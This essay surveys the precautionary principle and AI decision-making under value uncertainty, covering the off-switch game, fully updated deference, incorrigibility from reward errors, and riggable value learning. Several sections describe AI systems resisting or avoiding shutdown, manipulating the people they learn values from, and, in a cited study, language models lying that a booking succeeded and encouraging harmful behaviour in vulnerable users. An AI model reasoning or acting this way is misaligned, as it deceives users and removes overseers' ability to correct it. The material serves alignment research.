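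Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein attacks a version that hardly anyone holds. Most formulations apply only to severe threats, and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. But Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that requiring a minimum level of evidence doesn't stop the principle from contradicting itself. If the evidence for a precaution's side effects also reaches that level, the principle still recommends both for and against the precaution.

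Steel gives a better reply, based on history. He found that regulators have often responded too late to environmental dangers, with serious and lasting harm as a result. When he examined supposed cases of excessive precaution, he often found that there had been no regulation at all, or only a mild and easily reversed measure such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This is good evidence that regulators are biased towards delay when an influential group profits in the short term and the harm is uncertain or distant. It is weaker evidence about medicine, where delaying a treatment can kill patients.

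### Is precaution logically inconsistent?

Peterson (2006) made a more formal objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. He proved that even a modest version of the principle conflicts with conditions he thinks any rational decision rule should meet. In this version, an outcome is "fatal" if it is worse than some cut-off, and an agent must avoid an act that is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and their probabilities are not negligible.

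Two of Peterson's other conditions are standard. The agent must be able to rank all acts without going in circles, and must not prefer one act to another that does at least as well whatever happens. The third, which is his own, is that if a bad but nonfatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, there must be some reduction in the relative likelihood of a fatal outcome that would exactly make up for it.

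A rough example with two hypothetical pesticides illustrates the conflict. The second is likely to give a poorer harvest than the first but is less likely to kill a thousand people. Peterson's third condition implies that some reduction in the risk of death would exactly make up for the poorer harvest, making the two pesticides equally good. Yet the precautionary rule requires the agent to prefer the second because it is less likely to kill.

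In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) accepts the logic of Peterson's proof but rejects several of its premises. The proof needs a complete list of possible outcomes, and many people think precaution matters most when no such list exists. Peterson's version of the principle also compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act, so an act with three separate 10% chances of equally bad disasters would count as safer than an act with a single 15% chance.

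Boyer-Kassem also denies that a better harvest can make up for a greater risk of catastrophe. He argues that the point of the principle is that some outcomes are of a different kind. Peterson defended his theorem in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem maintained his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

Rejecting the trade-off avoids the contradiction, but an AI that treated a wrongful change to human heredity as fatal in this sense would have to let the disease continue, no matter how many patients could be cured. If it also treated mass deaths from the disease as fatal, it would face Sunstein's problem again, because its rule would forbid both options.

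### Three attempts at repair

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that precaution should mean maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. He limited this proposal to situations where nobody can say with any confidence how likely the outcomes are, the decision-makers care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the options maximin rejects could turn out unacceptably badly, and all the outcomes considered are realistic.

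These conditions make maximin much more plausible, but Steel objects that they make the decision easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires giving up almost nothing, many other rules recommend it too. The conditions therefore give little guidance when precaution requires a large sacrifice. Gardiner's second condition fails in the disease case because patients would care a great deal about being cured for good instead of being treated month by month.

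Steel treats the harm, the evidence and the response as adjustable, but sets two limits on how regulators may combine them. He says uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat. The response must also be proportionate, which means passing two tests. The consistency test rules out a precaution if the version of the principle that justifies it also recommends against it. The efficiency test selects the least costly of the remaining precautions.

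The rule "avoid anything that might cause deaths" fails the consistency test because it recommends against both giving the permanent cure, which could have lethal side effects, and withholding it. The rule "avoid heritable changes to everyone if there is some evidence that people would object" passes because it recommends withholding the permanent cure but allows a temporary treatment. The efficiency test then favours offering the temporary treatment over offering nothing, at least if we count deaths as harms.

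The rule passes partly because it doesn't count deaths from the disease as a harm that calls for precaution. Somebody could write an equally consistent rule that covers deaths and ignores heredity. Steel's method starts from a chosen safety target and looks for the lowest level of evidence at which the rule is still consistent, so the result depends heavily on who chooses the target.

Sunstein would keep a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks and weigh costs and benefits carefully. For irreversible harm, he draws on quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open while there is more to learn. This approach avoids a general ban on risk, but even a narrow rule against catastrophe can do harm. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* warns that eliminating the worst case may impose high risks and costs, give up large benefits or "miracles", or create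 new risks of unknown size.

### Does better science on the way justify more prevention now?

The economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) asked whether people should take more precautions today if they expect scientists to learn more about a danger. In their model, consumption causes pollution that builds up over time. Nobody yet knows how harmful the pollution is, but people will learn something about it before deciding how much to consume later.

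A cleaner environment works here like the money in Epstein's savings problem, so the expected information again has two opposing effects: it makes a reserve more useful, but also less necessary. For a standard family of utility functions, the first effect is larger when

$$-\frac{u'''(c)}{u''(c)}\;>\;2\left(-\frac{u''(c)}{u'(c)}\right)$$

Here *u*(*c*) is the utility of consuming *c*, and the primes mark its derivatives. The left side, called prudence, measures how much more people save when the future becomes riskier. The right side is twice their absolute risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, prudence is (γ + 1)/*c* and absolute risk aversion is γ/*c*, so the condition reduces to γ < 1.

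Epstein found the same threshold for savings. Economists often use values above 1, so in this model the prospect of better science is often a reason to do slightly less at first. People may still have strong reasons for a lot of prevention, but those reasons come from the danger itself.

### Unpleasant surprises

Gollier and his colleagues assumed that people know what might happen, but the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin (2013) based their case for precaution on possibilities nobody has thought of. Suppose we understand one option well, while another depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only the known risks will make the second option look better than it is.

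In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) turn this into a calculation. They add "none of the above" to the list of possibilities and give each entry a weight between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, the weights need not add up to 1. The agent can't know how its options would turn out if "none of the above" were true, but it may be able to set limits on how much their outcomes would differ.

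Suppose an AI is comparing the permanent cure with the temporary treatment. It has listed two possibilities and given each a weight of 1. The cure is 5 points better in one and 2 points worse in the other. The AI gives a weight of 0.2 to the case where something unlisted happens, and it thinks the treatment would then be between 4 and 40 points better.

Under weighted minimax regret, the AI chooses the option whose largest possible weighted loss is smallest. The treatment could lose 5 points and the cure could lose 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the AI chooses the treatment. Without the extra entry, it would have chosen the cure.

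Adding up the weighted scores instead gives no clear answer. The cure leads by 3 points on the listed possibilities, but the unlisted case favours the treatment by 0.8 to 8 points. Under this rule, the AI could be sure that the treatment scores higher only if the weight on the unlisted case were above 0.75.

All this assumes that surprises favour the treatment. If the disease might also mutate and become far more deadly, the treatment could turn out much worse than the cure. If the possible outcomes for the treatment ranged from 45 points worse than the cure to 40 points better, an agent using minimax regret would again choose the cure. Unknown unknowns support caution only when the agent has some reason to think that they are worse for one option than for the other.

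### Testing the rules on new drugs

Regulators can harm patients by approving drugs too quickly or too slowly, and both failures are well documented. *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson, 2007) describes a London trial in March 2006 in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill after receiving a new antibody called TGN1412. Many more people could have been hurt if a regulator had let such a drug go on sale untested. But slow approval also harms patients by keeping useful drugs from them, a problem critics call the "drug lag". Sunstein therefore asks whether long testing or quick approval is the precautionary choice.

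Suppose a drug will save 1,000 lives a year if it is safe. If it is unsafe, it will save nobody and kill 5,000 people before it can be withdrawn. Another year of trials would show whether it is safe. If there is a 10% chance that the drug is unsafe, approving it now saves 900 − 500 = 400 more lives on average than waiting. If the chance is 20%, approving it now saves 200 fewer. The strong principle forbids both approving and waiting in either case, while the Rio Declaration only rules out using uncertainty as an excuse to skip cost-effective safeguards.

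Steel's consistency test does better because its result can change with the evidence. Most drugs that enter human trials are never approved, so at first there is little evidence that delay will cause deaths, and a regulator can consistently insist on testing. After a drug has done well in several trials, the evidence that delay will cause deaths may be as strong as the evidence that approval will, and the rule that justified the first year of testing might not justify a fifth.

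The TGN1412 trial was a precaution, meant to find dangers before the drug reached patients, but it injured six people. Giving the drug to one volunteer first and waiting would have been a further precaution with few drawbacks, the kind Steel's efficiency test favours.

### When people disagree about what counts as harm

Everyone in the arsenic dispute agreed that deaths were bad, but they disagreed about how many there would be. Economists often build this separation of factual questions from value judgments into their methods. Manski quotes Paul Samuelson's view that an economist can examine the consequences of value judgments without sharing them. A value learner has no agreed judgments to start from. The philosopher David Resnik calls doubt about values "axiological uncertainty" and distinguishes it from a lack of scientific evidence.

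Uncertainty about values makes the paralysis objection harder to answer. In the disease case, the serious harm is leaving people ill on the health view, but the permanent cure on the heredity view. If a harm under any candidate value is enough to trigger the principle, it may rule out every option the AI has. Gardiner's second condition, that gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little, doesn't help, because how much they matter depends on which candidate value is right.

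The evidence threshold is easier to adapt, but only partly. Jeroen Hopster observes that writers on the principle agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. For factual claims, Resnik suggests signs of plausibility such as coherence, analogy, precedent and simplicity. An AI could ask whether a moral view is coherent and fits cases that people already agree on. Simplicity is a poor guide, though. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that absurd accounts of what people want can be as simple as any other.

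Irreversibility carries over better, because people who disagree about whether a heritable change would be good can still agree that nobody could undo it. But irreversibility alone can't decide between acting and waiting, since the deaths of patients during the delay are irreversible too. Steel's consistency test also carries over. The AI can apply the same rule to acting and to waiting under each candidate set of values, and check whether the rule permits any option.

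The Wingspread Statement also requires an open and democratic process that includes the people affected. This matters even more when values are in doubt, because most people can tell an AI something about what they would find unacceptable, even if they can't tell a toxicologist much about what arsenic does to the body. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, base the principle on present-day societies' wish to avoid morally unacceptable risks. This basis is harder to apply to a heritable cure, because many of the people it would affect are not yet born.

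Under the Wingspread rule, an AI that proposed a permanent change would have to show that the change was acceptable. This burden of proof would work only if someone else decided whether the AI had met it. If the AI were the judge, it would weigh the case by the same provisional values that had led it to propose the change.

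## Does uncertainty about human values make an AI ask before it acts?

Designers could try to impose a rule that people, not the AI, judge the AI's proposals. *The Off-Switch Game* explores the more hopeful possibility that an AI will choose to ask because it aims to serve people and is unsure what they want.

### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know *U*, the action's value to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the human's control. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to maximize the human's utility.

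Suppose the human is rational, which here means allowing the action if *U* is at least 0 and stopping it otherwise. The game's main theorem says that deferring is then never worse than the other two options, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Compared with the better of the other two options, the robot gains

$$\Delta=\min\Big\{P(U>0)\,E[U\mid U>0],\;\;P(U<0)\,E[-U\mid U<0]\Big\}$$

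The first quantity is what the robot would lose by always switching itself off and so missing the good actions. The second is what it would lose by always acting and so doing the harm the human would have prevented. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, with the human's decision as the free information.

Neth takes an example from Stuart Russell, one of the AI researchers who devised the game. A robot, Rob, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 points to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. If she says no, the result is 0, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

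Rob gains by asking only because Alice's answer depends on how much she values the hotel. If a random event such as a lightning strike could switch Rob off, Rob would learn nothing about that value by waiting to see whether it happened.

### Why a confident AI has less reason to ask

Now suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 points to Alice. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but asking gains only half a point.

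Occasional wrong answers can erase the half-point advantage of asking. Neth supposes that the answer Rob gets is sometimes the opposite of what Alice prefers, perhaps because he mishears her or she is deceiving herself. If this happens more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better on average by booking without asking. In the first version of the example, asking is better until the error rate reaches almost 31%.

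The same calculation applies to the permanent cure, which is worth 10 points if people would endorse it and −20 if they would not:

| Decision | Acting at once | Asking someone who is never wrong | Error rate above which acting at once is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Hotel, −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Cure, AI 80% sure of endorsement | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| Cure, AI 99% sure of endorsement | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

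An AI that is 99% sure would ask only if it expected the answer to be wrong less than 2% of the time. If each year of waiting loses 1 point, it would wait only about ten weeks for a perfect answer before preferring to go ahead.

If the AI has good grounds for being 99% sure, it probably should trust its own estimate over an unreliable answer. But Neth points out that the game was meant to spare designers from specifying human values correctly. If the AI's willingness to ask depends on its starting probabilities, designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard. An AI with strange starting probabilities could be confident that people would accept a plan that stopped climate change but permanently turned the sky orange, and carry it out without asking.

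Such an AI might still be willing to listen to people, as long as it was free to overrule them.

Neth's other objection is that an AI might not want the answer. As we saw earlier, risk-averse agents, which give extra weight to bad outcomes, can rationally turn down free information, and so can agents that aren't certain they will update correctly. Designers could avoid building risk-averse agents, but Neth replies that many people are risk-averse themselves and may want an AI that shares this attitude. Uncertainty about updating is harder to avoid, because any physical machine can malfunction and an advanced AI would presumably know this about itself.

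Neth accepts that an AI might still defer most of the time, but he doubts that we can guarantee it. Proofs that an AI will defer rely on strong assumptions that real systems may not satisfy, and weaker assumptions aren't enough to prove much.

### People who make mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* itself allows for some human error. In one version, the human is more likely to make the wrong decision when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

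$$\Delta=\sigma^{2}\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if overrides came at random. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and the human's decisions follow the action's value more closely. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has no reason to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is sure of its task and the toddler's decisions would have little to do with whether it was driving well.

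Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible. In simulations of the game, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive an order from a human at every step. One always obeys, while the other uses the orders to estimate what the human values and then does whatever is best by that estimate. If the second robot has the right model of the human, it does at least as well on average as the first. It obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. With a fallible human, it obeys less often as it learns, until it follows an order only when the order is the best choice.

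Milli and colleagues consider this desirable in the long run, since an AI that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders. They are more cautious about the near future, because the robot's model of people will be wrong. In their simulations, the human cared about ten features of each action. When the robot also considered features that didn't matter, it obeyed more than it needed to but still outperformed a robot that always obeyed. When it left out features that did matter, it obeyed too little and could do worse than if it had always followed orders.

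"Should Robots be Obedient?" suggests a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action after seeing only that order. If it has the right features and a suitable estimation method, the actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the robot should keep obeying. This test improved the robot's performance when features were missing and didn't reduce it when they weren't.

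A second problem with uncertainty arises when people can't rank the options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that someone who must choose between options they find incomparable may choose differently each time, which can make them look irrational to an AI. The AI then has less reason to defer to them. Many people might be unable to rank their descendants' consent against the lives of present patients if an AI asked them to.

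### Errors in the AI itself

A programmer's mistake can remove an AI's incentive to obey even when the human is almost always right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI that chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The risky action's value depends on what the human wants, which the human knows and the AI doesn't. There is also a 10% chance that a sign error in the AI's reward function makes it mistake the possible loss of 50 for a gain of 54.

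An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever the human says. It treats an order to stop as evidence about which of the two cases it is in, but thinks the risky action is better in both. This loses 50 points in 5% of games, which lowers the average score by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the human loses on average however well they play.

Carey then supposes that the AI must shut down when the human orders it to, whatever it calculates. The human can now order the safe action and shut down an AI that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty AI can avoid the situation in which the switch operates, it will, and the human loses again. Designers could try giving the AI as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. In Carey's examples, this works if avoiding the switch costs the AI a little reward, but fails if avoiding it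 brings a small gain, such as spare parts from the switch.

The test for missing features wouldn't catch every fault either. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. While it follows orders, its predictions about the human seem perfect, so it passes the test and then chooses the bad action forever. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can check separately and that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors.

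An AI can also lose its reason to defer because it doesn't represent its own uncertainty. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 imperfect choices by a human. Robots that kept a range of estimates sometimes deferred, but a robot that kept only its best estimate never did. They also prove that if communicating with the human reduces the robot's payoff by any amount, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

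### When the AI knows more than the people it asks

A superintelligence would know many things that people don't. Even a rational person can give the wrong answer if they lack the relevant facts.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an AI that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows whether its code suits the old or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the old code is worth 3 points on the old system and −1 on the new one. Running the new code is worth 5 points on the new system and −5 on the old one, because it crashes the computer.

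If the AI always asks, the person does best by saying no on the old system and yes on the new one, which earns the AI and the person 1 point on average. They earn 1.75 points on average if the AI runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, because the person no longer blocks old code that would have worked. So the AI shouldn't always ask, even though both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

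In this example, the AI could tell the person which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, it can safely leave the whole decision to the person. But when it can communicate only part of what it knows, it may defer less than if it could not communicate at all. Giving the person more information can also make the AI defer less.

A superintelligence could probably explain the risks of a permanent cure, but not everything it knew about human biology. Even so, only people would know whether they wanted the cure. If the superintelligence eventually learned that too, it would know everything relevant that people did, and in this model it would have no reason to ask.

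### Fully updated deference

The robot in the off-switch game can learn about *U* only from the human's decision to allow or stop the action. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that a robot with other sources of information about *U* might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

This possibility is central to what Yudkowsky and his colleagues call the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that thinks people want the world full of blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each equally likely. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer rushes to switch it off, so the AI concludes that people don't want them.

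If the AI guesses between the other two, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want. The AI should prefer to be switched off if it expects people to achieve more than half of what it could achieve by guessing correctly. So far, uncertainty has led it to accept the off switch.

But it could also resist, keep studying people until it knows which of the two they want, and then make that one. If the AI is much more capable than people, this plan is better than letting them take over. And because the AI can foresee this, it has a reason to resist while it is still uncertain.

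People in this example want neither paperclips nor staples. The AI's list of possible human values doesn't include what they do want, so it can study them forever without finding out. It would ask people their favorite color and use the answer to choose the color of the paperclips it fills the world with.

The AI doesn't need to become certain for this to happen. Yudkowsky says it will stop investigating when it no longer expects to find evidence worth looking for. Some candidate values may still fit everything it has seen, but it can average them and pursue the result as a fixed goal, as Dewey's agent does. Designers could try to prevent this by making the AI believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about human values. But then a person pressing the off switch would reveal nothing either, and the AI would have no reason to let them press it.

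Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that the problem lies in the AI's list of candidate values. If the list includes people's true values and the AI's probabilities are sound, then an AI that expects to serve those values better by staying on is probably right, and switching it off would be a mistake by people's own standards. Russell similarly told Astral Codex Ten that an AI could become sure of something as bad as paperclips only if its designers had given every better possibility a probability of zero.

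Russell added that the list needn't be perfect. Even if the AI's final values were slightly off and people got only 99.9% of what was possible, they would still be far better off than without its help. He also argued that continuing to observe is itself an action that people might object to, for example because it uses scarce resources. The AI should therefore ask about that too, unless it is sure that observing is harmless.

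Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people currently know how to write would lead the AI to values far from human ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is over whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

The earlier results on partial identifiability suggest that an AI could go wrong even if the true human values were among the candidates it considered. They don't prove that it would go as badly wrong as Yudkowsky expects, but they suggest that it is risky to rely on its final estimate being close to those values.

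If the defenders' reply is right, an off switch also loses much of its value, because people want one in case the method for learning values is wrong. If the AI accepts correction reliably only when that method would lead it to the right values anyway, designers still have to find such a method. With one, they could learn human values first and inspect the result before giving it to a powerful agent.

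Uncertainty may still be useful for a time. An AI that has a lot to learn, and isn't strong enough to resist people while it learns, has a good reason to ask them. Its designers could use that period to improve how it learns.

### Deference that doesn't depend on doubt

Some researchers have tried to make an AI accept correction no matter how confident it becomes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing that goal accepts updates to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several reward functions in strict order, so that the AI considers its task only after satisfying the safety requirements ranked above it. In the later of their two papers, Benavoli and colleagues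 similarly give shutdown instructions absolute priority over the task. *The Veto Variable* describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent that has no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. His proposal doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its goal.

If these methods worked, they would protect people from an AI that was confidently wrong. But an AI that always obeys a shutdown order may still act before anyone knows there is something to stop, and obeying afterwards would not undo a permanent change to human heredity.

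The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests an approach that covers asking as well as obeying. In the Arbital essay about the delivery robot that would take a detour to avoid correction, he imagines asking the customer whether the robot should avoid them to prevent them from correcting it. The customer would obviously say no. The robot could learn this preference about its own conduct the same way it learns where people want their parcels.

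Christiano contrasts this with Dewey's approach, in which the robot seeks correction because it expects the information to help. He finds Dewey's approach more attractive in principle but harder to apply to a machine that can't calculate all the probabilities. A robot that has learned when people want it to ask can use rougher methods. It may still consider how useful an answer would be, because that affects whether people want it to ask.

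Under Dewey's formula, an AI that was 99% sure people would endorse the permanent cure would gain almost nothing by asking them. But if it also knew that they wanted to make the decision themselves, it would still ask, even if it could already predict their answer.

The preference might also fail to have this effect if the AI simply added people's wish to be asked to its other goals, because a large enough expected benefit from the cure would outweigh that wish. Christiano mentions a design that avoids this trade-off, in which the AI chooses actions that people would approve of instead of weighing their approval against the results. Designers would still depend on the AI having learned correctly what people approve of, but they could check much of this on small decisions, such as where to deliver a parcel, before trusting it with an irreversible one.

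## Can acting early distort what the agent goes on to learn?

Small test decisions show what an AI has learned about people only if the AI hasn't shaped the answers it learned from. Good's theorem also assumes that an agent can observe information without changing it. But an AI that acts while still learning can affect what people tell it, and its provisional values may make one answer more convenient than another.

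In the disease case, the permanent change was worth 10 points if people endorsed it and −20 if they didn't, and a consultation that always gave the right answer was worth 8. A one-sided campaign might instead persuade everyone to say yes. If the designers defined the right values as whatever people say when the AI asks, the campaign is worth 10 points, so the AI has a reason to run it. If they defined them as what people would have endorsed without the campaign, the AI learns nothing from the answers and expects only 4 points, the same as acting without asking.

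*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general problem, in which an agent's present values lead it to manipulate the process that determines its later ones. The agent could do this subtly, by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired, or using leading questions. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

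### Cake or death

Armstrong's example is an agent that thinks there is a 50% chance it should bake people cakes and a 50% chance it should kill them. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts for one point under the view that favours it. Before acting, it can ask which view is correct.

An agent that judged its later actions by its present values would refuse to ask, just as the delivery robot avoided its customer. With Dewey's formula, the agent would ask. Asking gives it an equal chance of 1 or 3 points, for an average of 2, while causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5.

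But suppose the agent can already predict that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and three deaths still score 1.5, so it avoids the question and kills three people. If its options were instead three cakes or one death, it would give up some utility to hear the answer.

A rational agent can't treat facts this way. If it is sure that tomorrow's evidence will convince it of something, it should already be convinced. Armstrong proposes a matching rule for values, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics":

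$$E\big[P(U\mid f,a)\big]=P(U\mid f)$$

Whatever action *a* the agent takes, the probability it expects to give the candidate *U* later must equal the probability it gives *U* now. This must hold given any fact *f*, because an agent could otherwise exploit statements that mix facts and values. Suppose the agent is choosing between cake and death, and knows that it can make three of one and only one of the other, but not which is which. It would avoid hearing "the moral option is the hard one", although that sentence doesn't make either cake or death more likely to be the moral option. Armstrong concedes that the full rule may be too strict to be useful, and that it isn't clear how to build an agent that obeys it.

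### Choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) modeled the problem in a small simulation in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. An agent on a grid must learn whether to become a banker or a doctor. Money lies one square north of its starting point and a stethoscope one square south. The father stands one square west and the mother two squares east. Collecting the money adds 10 under the banker reward function, collecting the stethoscope adds 1 under the doctor reward function, and every step subtracts 0.1 under both.

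The first parent the agent visits tells it which career is correct, and the agent treats that answer as final. If it visits neither parent, it gives the two reward functions equal weight.

Suppose the agent knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Visiting the father and then fetching the stethoscope takes three steps and earns 0.7. Taking the money without asking either parent earns half of 10, minus 0.1, or 4.9. Visiting the mother, coming back and taking the money takes five steps and earns 9.5. The agent therefore asks the mother, even though the father is nearer, because her answer leads to a higher reward.

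The trip is also a waste, because going directly to the money would have saved 0.4 points whichever career was correct. But the agent can't count the money at its full value until it hears "banker".

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents by trial and error under four assumptions about the parents, and scored the results as if the mother's answer were the correct one:

| What the parents would say | What the agent learns to do | Score it expects | Score by the mother's answer | Score available by the mother's answer |
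|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same as each other, either answer equally likely | Asks the father, does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent already has all the information it needs and avoids having it confirmed. When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the agent cannot steer towards the better-paid career, so it asks the nearer parent. That would be harmless if the parents always agreed, but here they disagree half the time.

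### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

A learning process is riggable if the agent can push the result it expects in a direction of its choosing. To make this exact, Armstrong and colleagues use the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with:

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_m,\pi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h)\,R$$

Here *h*ₘ is what has happened so far, π is the agent's policy from then on, *h* is a complete history and *R* is a candidate reward function. The process is unriggable if, whatever has happened so far, this average is the same for every policy. Suppose a mother says "banker" and a father says "doctor". The average is the banker reward function if the agent visits the mother and the doctor reward function if it visits the father, so the process is riggable.

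Uninfluenceable learning satisfies a stronger condition:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Each μ is a possible environment, a full account of how the world responds to the agent's actions. The environment alone determines how likely each reward function is to be correct, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. Parents who always agree meet this condition, because their shared opinion is a fact that the agent can learn from either of them.

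Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, since an agent can't expect its actions to move its estimate of a fixed fact in a chosen direction. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it wants the other side to win. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

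*Rigged reward learning* gives the example of a household robot that expects its owner to come home in an hour and choose between tidying and cooking, with each equally likely. If the robot picks a task at random now, the odds stay the same and it gains an hour of work, but the owner may not want the task it picked.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same behaviour. This offers limited reassurance, because the uninfluenceable process may need odd reward functions. To match the agent that asks the nearer parent, it must use 1.5 times the banker reward function minus half the doctor one as the correct reward function where both parents would say "banker". That function penalises picking up a stethoscope.

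Learning processes that are unriggable but influenceable also tend not to stay unriggable. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that the robot's process is unriggable only if the robot thinks the two ways its parents could disagree are equally likely. If it finds one parent's diary, it will probably start to think one disagreement more likely than the other, and it can then choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. If the parents' answers have a common cause, the diary changes what the robot expects both parents to say, and it still can't steer the result.

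### Language models that learned to influence their users

A system can end up behaving this way without planning like the agent on the grid. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a language model on the approval or disapproval of simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed and users reacted badly when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

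In another setting, some users of a therapy chatbot gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Using other models to filter the training conversations helped in some cases but produced subtler manipulation in others.

Language models played the users in these experiments, and the researchers designed some of these simulated users to be easy to exploit. The training also rewarded approval itself, which is the design Dewey objected to. But the experiments show that ordinary training can lead an agent to identify the vulnerable users in a population without being told to look for them.

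### Removing the gain from manipulation

Armstrong's 2015 remedy was to compensate the agent for changes in its values. When it switches from one utility function to another, it receives the difference between the score it expected under the old function and the score it expects under the new one. It therefore gains nothing by blocking the switch or bringing it about. Until the switch, however, it plans as if its values will never change, and it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. This is dangerous if the agent can take irreversible actions before it has finished learning its values.

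*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines a different approach, direct learning, in which the agent treats the correct reward function as a hidden fact that its actions can't change, and what people say as only evidence about that fact. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this design for a robot that shares a human's reward function but doesn't know at first what it is. The robot would gain nothing by bribing the human to give a convenient answer, as long as it understood that the bribe had produced the answer.

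Under certain assumptions, a direct learner would interfere with people's answers only to make them more informative. The answers must affect the world only through the agent, and must carry no information about how the world works. The reward must also not depend on the answers themselves, so the assumptions fail for people who value having their say. Even when the assumptions hold, the agent might interrogate people by force to learn faster.

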